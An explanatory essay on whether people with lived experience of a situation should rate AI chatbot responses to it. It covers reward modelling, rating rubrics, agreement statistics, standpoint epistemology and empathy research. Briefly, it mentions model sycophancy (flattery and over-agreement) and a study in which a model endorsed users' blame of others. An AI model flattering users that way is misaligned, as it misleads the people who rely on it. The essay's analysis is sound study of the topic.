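# Should Raters with Lived Experience of a Situation Judge AI Responses to It?

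## How ratings shape AI responses, and who counts as having lived experience

Companies that build AI chatbots train and test them partly on the opinions of human raters, who read the chatbots' responses and record which ones they think are better. Many of those responses go to people in some kind of trouble. For example, someone who lost a job this morning might write to a chatbot about it. One reply might call the news a shock and ask how the person is holding up. Another might list what to do this week, such as filing for unemployment benefit, getting the severance terms in writing, and calling the landlord. A rater, who may or may not have lost a job too, then marks one reply as better. Do raters who have been through a situation choose differently from raters who have not, and if so, whose choice should count?

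Communication research tends to favour the first reply. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research: people tend to feel heard when a response draws them out, validates their emotions and shows understanding, while unsolicited advice tends to work against this. In the paper's own experiment, 968 participants offered support in text chats about troubles that included a lost job. But a language model played the partner who had lost the job, and a language model also scored the replies. Human raters compared conversations only in a follow-up. What helps people on average may not help someone whose rent is due on Friday, and the experiment had no real recipient in that position to ask.

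### From one choice to a trained model

A preference label records that a rater judged one response better than another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, represents it as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. It also warns that raters make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a response. In an early project at the AI developer Anthropic, they used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, but the developers still reduced each mark to a win or loss for training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The winning response only has to be better than the other one shown. If a rater who has lost a job finds both responses useless, the label still records a winner and leaves out that both were useless to the rater.

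Training a chatbot takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the labels. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

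The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. In the last step, the chatbot generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards responses that score higher.

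The rater pool, the set of people whose judgments go into training or testing, affects the result when a reward model is fitted to their labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of raters who have lost a job prefer the reply that asks how the person is holding up, against 40% of raters who have not. If one rater in ten has lost a job, 44% of all labels favour that reply, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly will put the reply with the to-do list ahead by 0.24 points. If half the raters have lost a job, the share rises to 60% and the reply that asks the question leads by 0.41 points, even though neither group's preferences have changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score reflects how the developer sampled the raters and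 combined their labels. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert adds that this single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture.

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and some companies also show ordinary users two replies side by side and record which they choose. AI models produce some of the labels too, but outsiders do not know what share. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released both its full human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the raters behind a given chatbot have lived through an experience such as losing a job or the death of a parent.

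Rubrics involve people earlier, when they write a list of criteria for a good response. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI responses in health conversations, reflects developers' habit of consulting mostly clinicians. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and an AI model does the grading. The physicians had to put into words beforehand what a good response contains, whereas a rater comparing two replies can reject one without explaining why. People with lived experience can probably recognise some qualities of a response more easily than they can describe them, and a rubric would miss those. Rubrics can be used for training as well as testing.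 *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses HealthBench's criteria into general ones that serve as training rewards.

For benchmarks, people score or compare responses from finished models, as visitors to the public site Arena do, and the models are ranked by the results. These ratings can influence which model a company releases or a customer picks, even if no one uses them for training.

### Who counts as experienced

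In *What is Lived Experience?*, a guide for the US health department, Guerrero Ramirez, Bradley and colleagues (2022) define lived experience as knowledge that comes from a person's perspective, identities and history, "beyond their professional or educational experience". Sorting raters requires a narrower definition. An experienced rater has lived through the situation that the AI response is about, and an inexperienced rater has not, even if they have studied it or worked with people in it. The same rater can be experienced for one response and inexperienced for another. For example, a widower who has never been out of work is an experienced rater for replies about the death of a spouse and an inexperienced one for replies about redundancy.

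A rater may be currently, previously or never affected by a situation. The first two groups both have lived experience, but they can judge the same response differently, so a single yes-or-no question at recruitment loses information. *Exploring the value of lived experience in a mental health research centre* notes that some people prefer the term "living experience" when the distress is ongoing. Time since the event also matters because circumstances change. Someone laid off in 2009, for example, remembers a different job market from today's. Wong, White and colleagues (2025), in *Lived Experience Engagement in Service Design and Improvement*, interviewed six members of an advisory team at an Australian mental health service, and two of them wanted the team to include people with "recent experience", who would know the current system.

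How severe an experience must be to count is harder to define. *What Is the Value of Lived Experience Within Mental Health Professionals* (Davis and Clibbens, 2026) reports disagreement over the nature and degree of the troubles that should count as lived experience of mental ill health, and other situations seem to have no natural threshold either. Job loss, for example, can mean two weeks between jobs or two years without work that end with the sale of a house. A study that treats these cases alike averages over people who may have little in common.

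Guerrero Ramirez and colleagues count family members among people with lived experience. Wong and colleagues interviewed three carers and three "consumers", the Australian term for people who have mental health troubles themselves. One carer had at first doubted that both groups belonged on one team, because their perspectives conflict. Six interviews are too few to show how common such conflict is. Still, it seems clearer to say that a carer has lived through a different situation. If a man has depression, his wife has lived experience for rating a reply to another wife in her position, but she lacks it for rating a reply to him, even if she is unusually well informed.

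Some people are both clinician and patient. Davis and Clibbens list several names for them, including "prosumer" (professional and consumer) and the older "wounded healer". The people running a rater pool can record both facts about such a person. But Davis and Clibbens's review also counted second-hand experience, gained as a carer, a professional or an observer, as lived experience. By that standard every psychiatric nurse has lived experience of mental illness, so nobody could compare experience with training.

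Recruitment can misclassify raters even when lived experience is precisely defined. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people label ambiguous posts for hate speech and asked each whether their connection to the topic was direct personal experience, close community membership, professional or academic contact, or interested observation. For 97 of them, the answer matched the recruitment platform's screening. The other seven had been recruited as people without relevant experience but reported direct personal experience, in scenarios where the screening was narrower than the question. Such errors put experienced raters into the comparison group, which tends to make any difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

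The support seeker is the person who wrote to the chatbot about their own problem. Anyone else who rates the response is an onlooker, even if they have lived through a similar situation. The support seeker knows things that no onlooker does, such as whether their landlord is patient, but may also like being agreed with. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the replies, given the risk of sycophancy, which is flattery and over-agreement by the model.

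Training in a field is different from lived experience. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) graded AI answers to people whose partners spy on them or harass them through phones and accounts. None of the researchers had experienced partner violence, though two had formal training in advocacy for survivors. They left one criterion to 114 survivors, who had lived experience of abuse but were judging answers to other people's questions, taken from earlier research, Reddit and Quora. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) used a looser substitute for patients. They had two lay annotators judge which patient queries called for empathy, reasoning that lay people are closer to the patient's view. But the annotators' lack of medical training did not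 make them patients; they were graduates in computer science and linguistics, recruited through departmental channels.

Raters with lived experience do not always give different labels from raters without it. In the study by Munir and colleagues, experienced participants felt that the posts touched their own identity or experience more than other participants did, but the two groups' ratings of harm did not differ. Even when labels do differ, whose labels should count is a normative question that the difference alone cannot settle. Raters who have lost a job might favour one reply because they know what the first day after losing a job is like, or because they are reliving a quarrel with their own employer. Where labels do not differ, changing the mix of raters leaves the reward model much the same, so the case for the change has to rest on something other than better responses.

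### What a rating can be about

Both questions may have different answers depending on what the rater judges.

| Object of the rating | Question for the rater | In the case of the lost job |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is the information correct? | Does severance pay really delay the benefit? |
| Safety | Could the response do harm? | Does it urge the person to cash in a pension today? |
| Tone | How does it sound? | Is it warm, brisk, preachy? |
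| Feeling understood | Would the person feel that the response grasped the situation? | Does it see that the job was also where their friends were? |
| Actionability | How far could a person in the situation follow the advice? | Can someone without an income "see a lawyer"? |

Prakash and colleagues divided the rating of AI responses between experts and survivors. Experts rated accuracy, safety and completeness, meaning whether an answer left out anything necessary. Survivors rated actionability by answering two questions about how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. The researchers assumed that only survivors could meaningfully judge actionability, but they did not test this, since no expert rated it for comparison.

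A pleasant tone can also hide what a reply does. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, distinguish between soothing a person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of who is to blame. For example, a reply that calls the former boss a snake endorses the person's account. When the researchers told a model to answer as a friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than by default. When told to answer as a therapist, it endorsed less and reframed more. Lay raters found the two styles similarly helpful, and their majority vote caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained annotators had identified. "Lay" here means without clinical training, so the study leaves open whether lived experience would have helped.

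### Measuring agreement and difference

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same item the same rating. The raw percentage overstates agreement, because two people who tick boxes at random will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Randhawa and colleagues had two annotators judge whether each of 1,296 queries called for an emotional reaction. The annotators agreed on 981 of them, or 76%. Chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement, so kappa was 0.52. Researchers usually call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

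Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most replies if one answer is rare, as "unsafe" often is. If two raters each flag five replies in a hundred and never the same one, they agree on 90% of the replies, but kappa is slightly below zero. For similar reasons, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappas across studies.

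The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits ratings on a scale and can handle more than two raters. It usually gives the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the items. Among the survivors Prakash and colleagues surveyed, it was below 0.4, so most of the variation came from the raters and from noise. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) compares two common versions. If one rater always gives a point less than another, the consistency version ignores the gap, while the absolute-agreement version counts it. Researchers can also use the ICC to measure how much of the variation comes from differences between raters. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, which means the physicians were about equally strict.

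F1 measures how well one set of yes-or-no judgments matches a reference set. It combines precision, the share of a rater's flags that are also in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's flags that the rater finds, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If experts call twelve replies unsafe and another group flags ten, including six of those twelve, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.55. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so both answers count equally even when one is rare.

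Cohen's d expresses the gap between two groups' average ratings in standard deviations, the usual measure of how spread out ratings are. If experienced raters give a reply 3.5 out of 5 on average, inexperienced raters give it 3.0, and the standard deviation in each group is 1, then d is 0.5. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because d compares only averages, it can be zero even when everyone in one group rates a reply 3 and the other group splits evenly between 1 and 5.

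## Arguments for and against giving people with experience more say

Philosophers have long argued over whether living through something helps a person know about it. Several of their arguments are relevant to who should rate AI responses, but none supports giving experienced raters more say about everything. An argument for trusting these raters on a response's tone may not apply to its factual accuracy, and an argument for including them may not justify giving their labels more weight than anyone else's.

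### What a social position lets people see

According to standpoint theory, people at the bottom of a social hierarchy can know some things better than the people above them. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) recounts how Hegel applied the idea to slaves and masters, Marx and Engels to workers, and feminists such as Nancy Hartsock and Dorothy Smith to women. Smith pointed out that women did most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, and the better they did it, the less men noticed it as work.

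Critics often took standpoint theory to mean that oppressed people automatically know better. According to Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, everyone in the debate now agrees that a workable version can't assume this, or assume that all members of a group share some fixed nature. She argues that people's social position can give them access to evidence that others lack. Her example is Blanche, a black housekeeper in a novel by Barbara Neely, who solves a murder in the rich white family she works for. The family talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she takes out their rubbish. She checks what she notices against what other members of the black community know about the family. She also reads character quickly, because her living depends on it. Since Blanche is fictional, the example shows how such an advantage could arise but can't show how often it does.

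Someone who has claimed unemployment benefit may have similar advantages. They may know that staff at the benefits office rarely answer the phone, and may have learned from others in the queue that this is normal. A rater who has never claimed would probably think "call the benefits office" is easy advice to follow. Wylie's argument therefore supports using experienced raters to judge actionability and the parts of safety that depend on how events unfold. For example, a survivor of abuse may see at once that changing a shared password will alert the partner who is reading the messages. Such raters are not neutral, but Wylie argues that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting things right, though distance sometimes helps.

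Standpoint theory supports preferring raters with lived experience more strongly in some situations than in others. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, extends the idea of a social position beyond race and gender to groups such as night-shift workers, who face much the same difficulties in Seattle as in Kansas City. Benefit claimants seem to be such a group. Bereaved people have less in common beyond practical tasks such as arranging funerals and dealing with probate, so the theory gives little reason to prefer them as judges of a condolence message.

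Harding values marginalised lives mainly as a source of questions. She writes that they provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions". On that view, people with experience of a situation are most useful before rating begins, when someone chooses the rubric's questions. People who have never been short of money may write a rubric for replies about job loss without asking what the advice would cost to follow.

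Harding also explains why the usual checks would miss such an omission. When scientists repeat one another's experiments, differences in their results reveal only the values on which they differ, so shared values go undetected. Inter-rater agreement has the same weakness. A pool of people who have always had a salary could agree almost perfectly that "take a few months to work out what you really want" is good advice.

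Many standpoint theorists add that experience alone does not give people a standpoint. People achieve one by working out, often together, how their circumstances shape what they know. Milanovich defends this requirement, and Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues that outsiders can meet it too, so men, for example, can achieve a feminist standpoint. If so, asking raters whether they have ever lost a job is a crude way to find the people who know most. A welfare adviser who has listened to claimants for years might judge actionability better than someone who was once out of work for a fortnight and never discussed it with anyone.

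### Knowing what an experience is like

For grief, a better argument is that nobody can know what some experiences are like before having them. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows everything science can teach about colour, but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because in practice people can't learn what it is like any other way. Paul argues that having a first child is another example, and that listening to parents or babysitting a niece is no substitute. People without children therefore can't put a value on what parenthood would be like for them, and can't rationally decide for or against it on that basis.

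If bereavement is like this, raters who have never been bereaved lack knowledge relevant to judging whether a response would make a grieving person feel understood. The argument does not extend to checking facts, because Mary knew all the science before she left the room and could have graded a chatbot's answers about light and the eye without a mistake.

Even when the question is whether a response would make someone feel understood, Paul's conclusion does not by itself show that people with the experience should be the raters. A rater has to judge which words would help someone in that state, and a person can remember grief vividly without knowing what would have helped. The rater's experience also has to match the other person's closely enough. Paul notes that some new parents feel elation and others despair, and a mother who was elated may know little about postnatal depression.

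Outsiders may also know more than Paul allows. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply in the same volume of the journal, argues that people can partly know a new experience from similar ones they have had, and that this is often enough for them to estimate how desirable they would find it. Someone who has been through a divorce might understand part of what a widow feels. How much outsiders can understand probably depends on the experience. *Mother Knows Best*, a paper on the ethics of pregnancy, argues that it is difficult to convey to people who have never been pregnant what pregnancy is like.

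Some experiences also change people's core preferences, which Paul calls personal transformation. This can count against experienced raters. A man who lost his sight twenty years ago knows what blindness is like, but he may want different things from a chatbot user who lost their sight last week.

Psychologists had often explained autistic people's social difficulties as a deficit in reading other minds. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, Milton (2012) replied that non-autistic people are often "wildly inaccurate" about autistic people too, and called this mutual failure of understanding the double empathy problem. His short paper defines the problem and argues for it but presents no data. *Theory of autistic mind* reports that more recent studies have begun to show that non-autistic people have trouble inferring autistic people's feelings and mental states.

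This argument applies to tone and feeling understood. A reply that most raters find warm might strike an autistic reader as vague or intrusive, and autistic raters are more likely to notice. By the same reasoning, they should have no advantage in judging replies to non-autistic people. But Milton suggests that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, perhaps because they need to in order to get by, much as Blanche needs to understand her employers. Researchers could test this by having both groups rate replies to both kinds of reader. If the two groups misread each other equally, each will judge replies to its own members more accurately, by a similar margin. If Milton is right, autistic raters will lose less accuracy than non-autistic raters when they judge replies to the other group.

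### Credibility and fair representation

In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects that Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father replies, "there's female intuition, and then there are facts." In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the scene to introduce the wrong done to people when prejudice leads others to believe them less than they should. The listener may miss out on knowledge, and the speaker suffers an insult to their standing as someone who knows things.

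An AI developer could wrong a rater in this way, for example by discarding labels from people diagnosed with psychosis because it assumes they must be unreliable. A developer that simply hires whoever is available does not fit the definition, because Fricker excludes honest and even careless mistakes that involve no prejudice.

Fricker argues that listeners should match their belief to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, rather than defer to the speaker. On this view, a developer would have to find out how reliable experienced raters are on each kind of question. She describes an overworked GP whose patients credit him with specialist knowledge he doesn't have, and who worries that his best advice may mislead them. A widow rating a reply about inheritance tax is in much the same position, because her grief may help her judge whether the reply is tactless but not whether it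 gives the correct tax threshold.

Fricker sets aside the question of how to distribute credibility fairly because credibility, unlike money, is not generally limited. A listener can usually believe one speaker more without believing another less. Influence over a reward model is limited, however, because giving one group a larger share of the labels leaves a smaller share for the others. Developers therefore need a principle for dividing it.

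Fair representation is one principle that supports giving people with experience more say. Preference labels help determine how a chatbot will respond to disabled people, for example, and people who have to live with a decision should have some part in making it. This holds even if their labels match everyone else's, just as a citizen's right to vote does not depend on changing the result. Milton complains, partly on these grounds, that the autism industry lets autistic people take part only as a "tokenistic gesture". In the hate-speech study by Munir and colleagues, participants with lived experience rated harm much as the others did, so fairness would be the main reason left for including them.

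Fair representation is a reason to have people with experience provide a share of the labels, but not to give their labels extra weight. The argument is strongest for judging tone, whether a reply makes people feel understood, and whether they can act on it, because the right answer depends partly on their own needs. It gives nobody authority over facts, such as whether severance pay delays a benefit, because a vote can't settle them. Raters who pick one of two replies under someone else's instructions also have little say. If fairness is the reason for including people, they have at least as good a claim to help write the instructions.

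### Selection, variety and lowered expectations

Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, accepts the basic ideas of standpoint theory but attacks the habit of deference that often accompanies it. A journalist offered him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". She was thinking of a poor, segregated community, but Táíwò, a professor whose parents came to the United States as skilled workers, hadn't grown up in one either. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone. The advantages that get people into positions of influence often make them unlike the people they are supposed to represent.

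A developer can easily fix part of this by asking raters about the experience itself, instead of using a racial category to stand in for it, as Helen did. The selection problem remains, because paid rating requires an internet connection, free hours and enough stability to finish the task. People who lost a job and soon found another are probably easier to recruit than people who lost a job and then their home. But Táíwò grants that deferring to whoever is in the room is often an improvement on what came before. His argument seems too weak to justify leaving out experienced raters, though it counts against treating those who take part as spokespeople for the rest.

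Táíwò would rather create new ways for people to work together, and his example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water source in 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming, while the state's environmental agency insisted it was safe. Residents couldn't prove by smell that the water contained lead, so they collected samples and worked with scientists who could test them in laboratories. Raters could divide the work of judging facts and safety in a similar way. Raters with lived experience would flag advice that went wrong for them, and specialists would establish whether it was false or dangerous.

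People who share an experience would still disagree even if recruitment were better. Harding argues that there is no typical woman's life, and that different women's lives are in some respects opposed. Milanovich reports a proposal by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that a group's standpoint is whatever view would win a vote among all its affected members. A reward model works much like such a vote. If 55% of bereaved raters find talk of an afterlife comforting and 45% can't bear it, the model will favour replies that mention an afterlife for everyone, even though a chatbot could give the two groups different replies.

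Milanovich objects to Bright's proposal because members of a mistreated group may have absorbed the beliefs that justify their treatment. Milton describes a similar process among autistic people as internalised oppression. Someone whom officials have treated curtly for two years may expect no better and give a curt reply a good rating. This would distort ratings of tone and of feeling understood, which people with experience are otherwise well placed to judge. But a rater who seems to have lowered their standards may simply know more about what life in the situation is like. Health researchers face the same difficulty when they ask patients to rate how bad their own illness is.

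### What the arguments predict

Wylie and Sismondo say in *Standpoint Theory* that the theory's most controversial claim is that some positions can produce "a privileged perspective, not merely another perspective". Applied to rating, this would mean that raters with lived experience can judge responses more accurately, not just differently. Other arguments imply that these raters will be kinder or harsher.

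| Prediction about experienced raters | Reason to expect it | What a study would find |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | They have evidence or memories that others lack | Their ratings come closer to an independent standard |
| Merely different | Their own case was unusual, or their preferences have changed | The groups disagree, but neither comes closer to the standard |
| Kinder to the response | They have come to expect little | They give higher marks, even to poor replies |
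| Harsher on the response | They notice faults that others miss | They give lower marks, especially to advice that sounds good but doesn't work |

The same experienced raters might be harsher on impractical advice because they judge it more accurately, and too kind to a cold tone because they are used to it. Raters can also be harsh on a response without being harsh on the person who receives it. A rater who feels for the person may mark down a glib reply, while one who thinks "I got through it, so can you" may prefer a brisk one. Some psychology experiments have found that people who have endured a hardship can be harsher on others struggling with it.

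A difference in average ratings between raters with and without experience therefore can't show which group is right. The natural standard for whether a response makes someone feel understood is the support seeker's own rating. For actionability, it is whether people in the situation manage to follow the advice. For factual accuracy, it is an expert check, and none of these arguments is a reason to expect experienced raters to judge facts better.

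## Psychology experiments on empathy between people with a shared ordeal

Psychologists have tested some of these predictions by asking people who had or hadn't been through an ordeal to judge a stranger facing it. Those who had been through it usually felt more for the stranger, but they were no better at telling what the stranger felt, and in several studies they were worse. They were also sometimes harsher than people without the experience when the stranger gave up or lashed out.

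### Why memories of distress lose their force

People who have just eaten a large meal overestimate how well they will resist food later. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein described the general pattern, now called the hot–cold empathy gap, in 1996. People in a "cold" state, who feel no strong emotion or need, underestimate the force of "hot" states such as hunger, pain, fear and craving.

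People who have been through an ordeal can still underestimate how distressing it is, because they remember the facts of their distress but can't revive the feeling. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) gives the example of divorce. A divorced person can remember being more distraught than ever before, but can't feel that distress again at will. Since thinking about the divorce no longer hurts, they may conclude that it hurt less than it did.

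*Changing Places*, a review of this research (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), describes an experiment in which people made this mistake about themselves. Participants took a memory test while ice water caused them pain, which lowered their scores. Later they estimated how much the pain had affected them. Those who were no longer in pain underestimated its effect, and only those who were touching ice water again judged it accurately.

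People make the same mistake about others, because they often work out how a stranger feels by imagining themselves in the stranger's place. At a campus gym, Van Boven and Loewenstein asked visitors about three hikers lost without food or water. Of the visitors asked before exercising, 57% thought thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers than hunger, compared with 88% of those asked after exercising.

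People seem to project their own feelings less onto strangers they see as different. In a later experiment that Van Boven and colleagues report, participants ate salty snacks with or without water and then judged what would bother lost hikers most. When the hikers shared the participants' politics, 71% of participants without water chose thirst, compared with 20% of those with water. When the hikers held opposing views, the figures were 37% and 25%. A rater who recognises their own past in a support seeker's message is therefore probably more likely than other raters to assume the support seeker feels as they would.

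Loran Nordgren and colleagues had participants judge solitary confinement, sleep deprivation or exposure to cold as a method of interrogation. Some participants judged the method while feeling a mild form of the distress it causes (exclusion, tiredness or cold). They were more likely than the others to call the method torture and to want it forbidden. Nearly everyone has felt left out, tired or cold, so the other participants presumably remembered the experience but were not having it at the time.

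If the same is true of grief or unemployment, raters who are currently grieving or unemployed will probably judge differently from raters who went through it years ago. The second group may have lost part of what set them apart from people who never went through it.

### When survivors are harsher

Ruttan and colleagues predicted that people who had got through an ordeal would be harsher on someone who failed at it than people who had never faced it would be. Survivors can no longer feel how hard it was, but they know that they managed, so they may wonder why the other person can't. The researchers tested this prediction in four studies, and in a fifth they asked whether people expect this harshness.

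The first study took place at a polar plunge, an event where people jump into icy water. Fifty-four people from the Chicago area read about Pat, who joins a plunge team, waits in the cold in his swimming trunks and leaves without going in. A random half answered questions about Pat before their own plunge, and the others answered within a week afterwards. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for him and more contempt. However, those who answered beforehand still had to plunge, and if they were nervous, that could have made them kinder to Pat than someone with no plunge ahead of them would have been.

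The plungers might also have been harsher because they had learned that the water was bearable. To check this, the researchers invented an unfamiliar employment test, 20 minutes of memorising nine-digit numbers, and randomly divided 135 students into three groups. All three judged an employee who had wanted to do well on the test but became too tired to finish it. One group judged the employee while still tired from taking the test, another did so a week after taking it, and the third never took it. If knowledge of the test made people harsh, the students who were still tired should have been harsh too, but they were the kindest of the three groups.

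| Judgment | Never affected | Previously affected | Currently affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion for Pat, who avoids the plunge (1–7) | 4.60 | 3.54 | not tested |
| Competence of the tired employee (0–100) | 47.37 | 41.86 | 54.29 |
| Willingness to rehire the employee (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.36 | 4.98 |
| Compassion for an unemployed man who sells drugs (1–7) | 4.78 | 4.36 | 5.15 |
| Compassion for a bullied teenager who lashes out (1–7) | 5.43 | 4.89 | not tested |
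| Compassion for a bullied teenager who copes (1–7) | 5.68 | 5.98 | not tested |
| Compassion for a grieving teenager who lashes out (1–7) | 4.05 | 4.15 | not tested |

In the unemployment study, 227 Americans recruited online read about a man who applies for many jobs, fails to find work, and accepts a friend's offer to sell small quantities of illegal drugs. People who had once been unemployed and now had jobs felt the least compassion for him. They also agreed least that unemployment is difficult to overcome, which statistically accounted for part of their lower compassion.

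Researchers cannot randomly assign people to unemployment, so other differences between the groups may explain the result. Everyone in the previously unemployed group had found work again, and some of them may have had an easier search than the people who were still looking. If so, they were right that their own unemployment was not so hard to overcome. Ruttan and colleagues accept that survivors are not necessarily wrong about the ordeal itself.

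In the fourth study, researchers asked 323 people whether they had ever been bullied or teased, then gave each one of three stories at random. In the first, a bullied teenager attacks his tormentors and other students nearby, and several need medical attention. In the second, he is hurt but keeps enduring the bullying. In the third, a teenager commits the same violence out of grief for a dead brother or sister. Participants who had been bullied felt less compassion than the others for the bullied teenager who turned violent, but slightly more for the one who coped. The two groups did not differ in their compassion for the grieving teenager, so the bullied participants were not simply less tolerant of violence or of people who lose control.

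These effects are small to medium. The differences in compassion, contempt and evaluations range from about 0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations, and the largest come from the small study at the plunge. The evidence that survivors are harsher than people who were never affected is also weaker than it first seems, because in the fatigue and unemployment studies, Ruttan and colleagues compared the previously affected group with the other two groups combined, and the currently affected participants raised that combined average. The gap in compassion between the previously and the never unemployed is 0.42 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Tested separately, with groups of this size, it would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap between the previously and the currently unemployed is almost twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance.

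The evidence that survivors are harsher than outsiders therefore comes mostly from the plunge study and from the teenager who lashes out in the bullying study. Bullying survivors rated the teenager who copes more favourably in general than outsiders did, but their extra compassion for him could be due to chance.

In the last study, 112 people read about the violent teenager and chose which of two teachers he should approach for a lenient punishment, one who had overcome bullying as a teenager or one who had never been bullied. Ninety-nine chose the teacher who had been bullied, including 42 of the 45 participants who had been bullied themselves. A developer that recruits experienced raters because it expects them to be lenient would be relying on the same intuition as these participants.

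No other team seems to have published a direct replication of these studies. The nearest follow-up is by Ruttan herself, with new co-authors. She and Katherine DeCelles had studied compassion separately and sometimes reached contradictory results, according to the Rotman School of Management, where both work. They suspected that the difference came from how people explain their own recovery. *Relational Attributions for One's Own Resilience Predict Compassion for Others* (Ruttan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most people who had overcome unemployment credited themselves. Those who credited help from others felt more compassion for people struggling with troubles such as bereavement, divorce or bullying at work. Prompting people to remember such help had mixed results. Survivors are therefore not bound to be harsh, but most explain their recovery in the way associated with less compassion.

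### More sympathy

Most earlier research had found that experience makes people kinder. In a study by Daniel Batson and colleagues (1996), which Ruttan and colleagues summarise, people who had had acne when younger felt more empathy and compassion than others when reading about a teenager with acne. In another study, people who had been abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused. In such studies, the people in need were going through an ordeal and had not visibly failed to cope with it.

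*Epidemiology of compassion*, a literature review, lists 13 tests of whether people who have been through adversity are more compassionate, and nine found that they are. This count gives weak results the same weight as strong ones. It also mixes people who had been through the same ordeal as the person in need with people who had suffered in other ways. That difference may matter for choosing raters. According to the literature summary in *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy*, experience raises empathy mainly when the other person's pain is of a similar kind. A rater who has been bereaved would then have little extra sympathy for someone who has lost a job.

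Sara Hodges and colleagues (2010) measured both sympathy and accuracy in three groups of 20 women: those who had never been mothers, those pregnant with their first child, and those who had just given birth to their first. The women watched videos of new mothers and responded to them. The closer a viewer's experience was to that of the mother in the video, the more concern she expressed. The filmed mothers later saw the responses and felt more empathy in those from women with closer experience. But the new mothers among the viewers were no better than the others at identifying what the filmed mothers were thinking and feeling, although Van Boven and colleagues note that these viewers believed they understood more. The new mothers also tended to project their own experiences onto the women they watched.

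With only 20 women in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, it shows that a person can feel understood by someone who is no better than a stranger at telling what they are thinking.

### Less accuracy

Later studies with more participants found that people who had been through a similar experience tended to judge others' emotions less accurately. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, had expected the opposite. In the first of their four studies, 207 Americans watched videos of young women describing something painful, such as signs that a partner was cheating or a fight with a parent. The viewers rated how strongly each woman felt each of ten emotions and how familiar her experience was to them. The researchers then compared the emotion ratings with the women's own. The more familiar the experience was, the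 further the viewers' ratings tended to be from the women's. The relationship was modest, with familiarity and the viewing instructions together explaining 10% of the variation in accuracy.

In that study, viewers could call an experience familiar if it had happened to a friend. For the last two studies, Israelashvili and colleagues used new videos, asked only about first-hand experience, and registered their plans in advance. They found the same pattern. In the fourth study, viewers who had been through something similar felt more distress of their own after the video, and this partly explained why they were less accurate.

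The first study's standard of accuracy is open to question. The women in the videos rated their emotions about a year after the recording, when most were probably in a cold state. If they underestimated how upset they had been, viewers who correctly saw strong emotion would have received poor accuracy scores. Viewers who tend to choose high numbers on any scale would also report both more familiarity and stronger emotions, and could look inaccurate for that reason alone.

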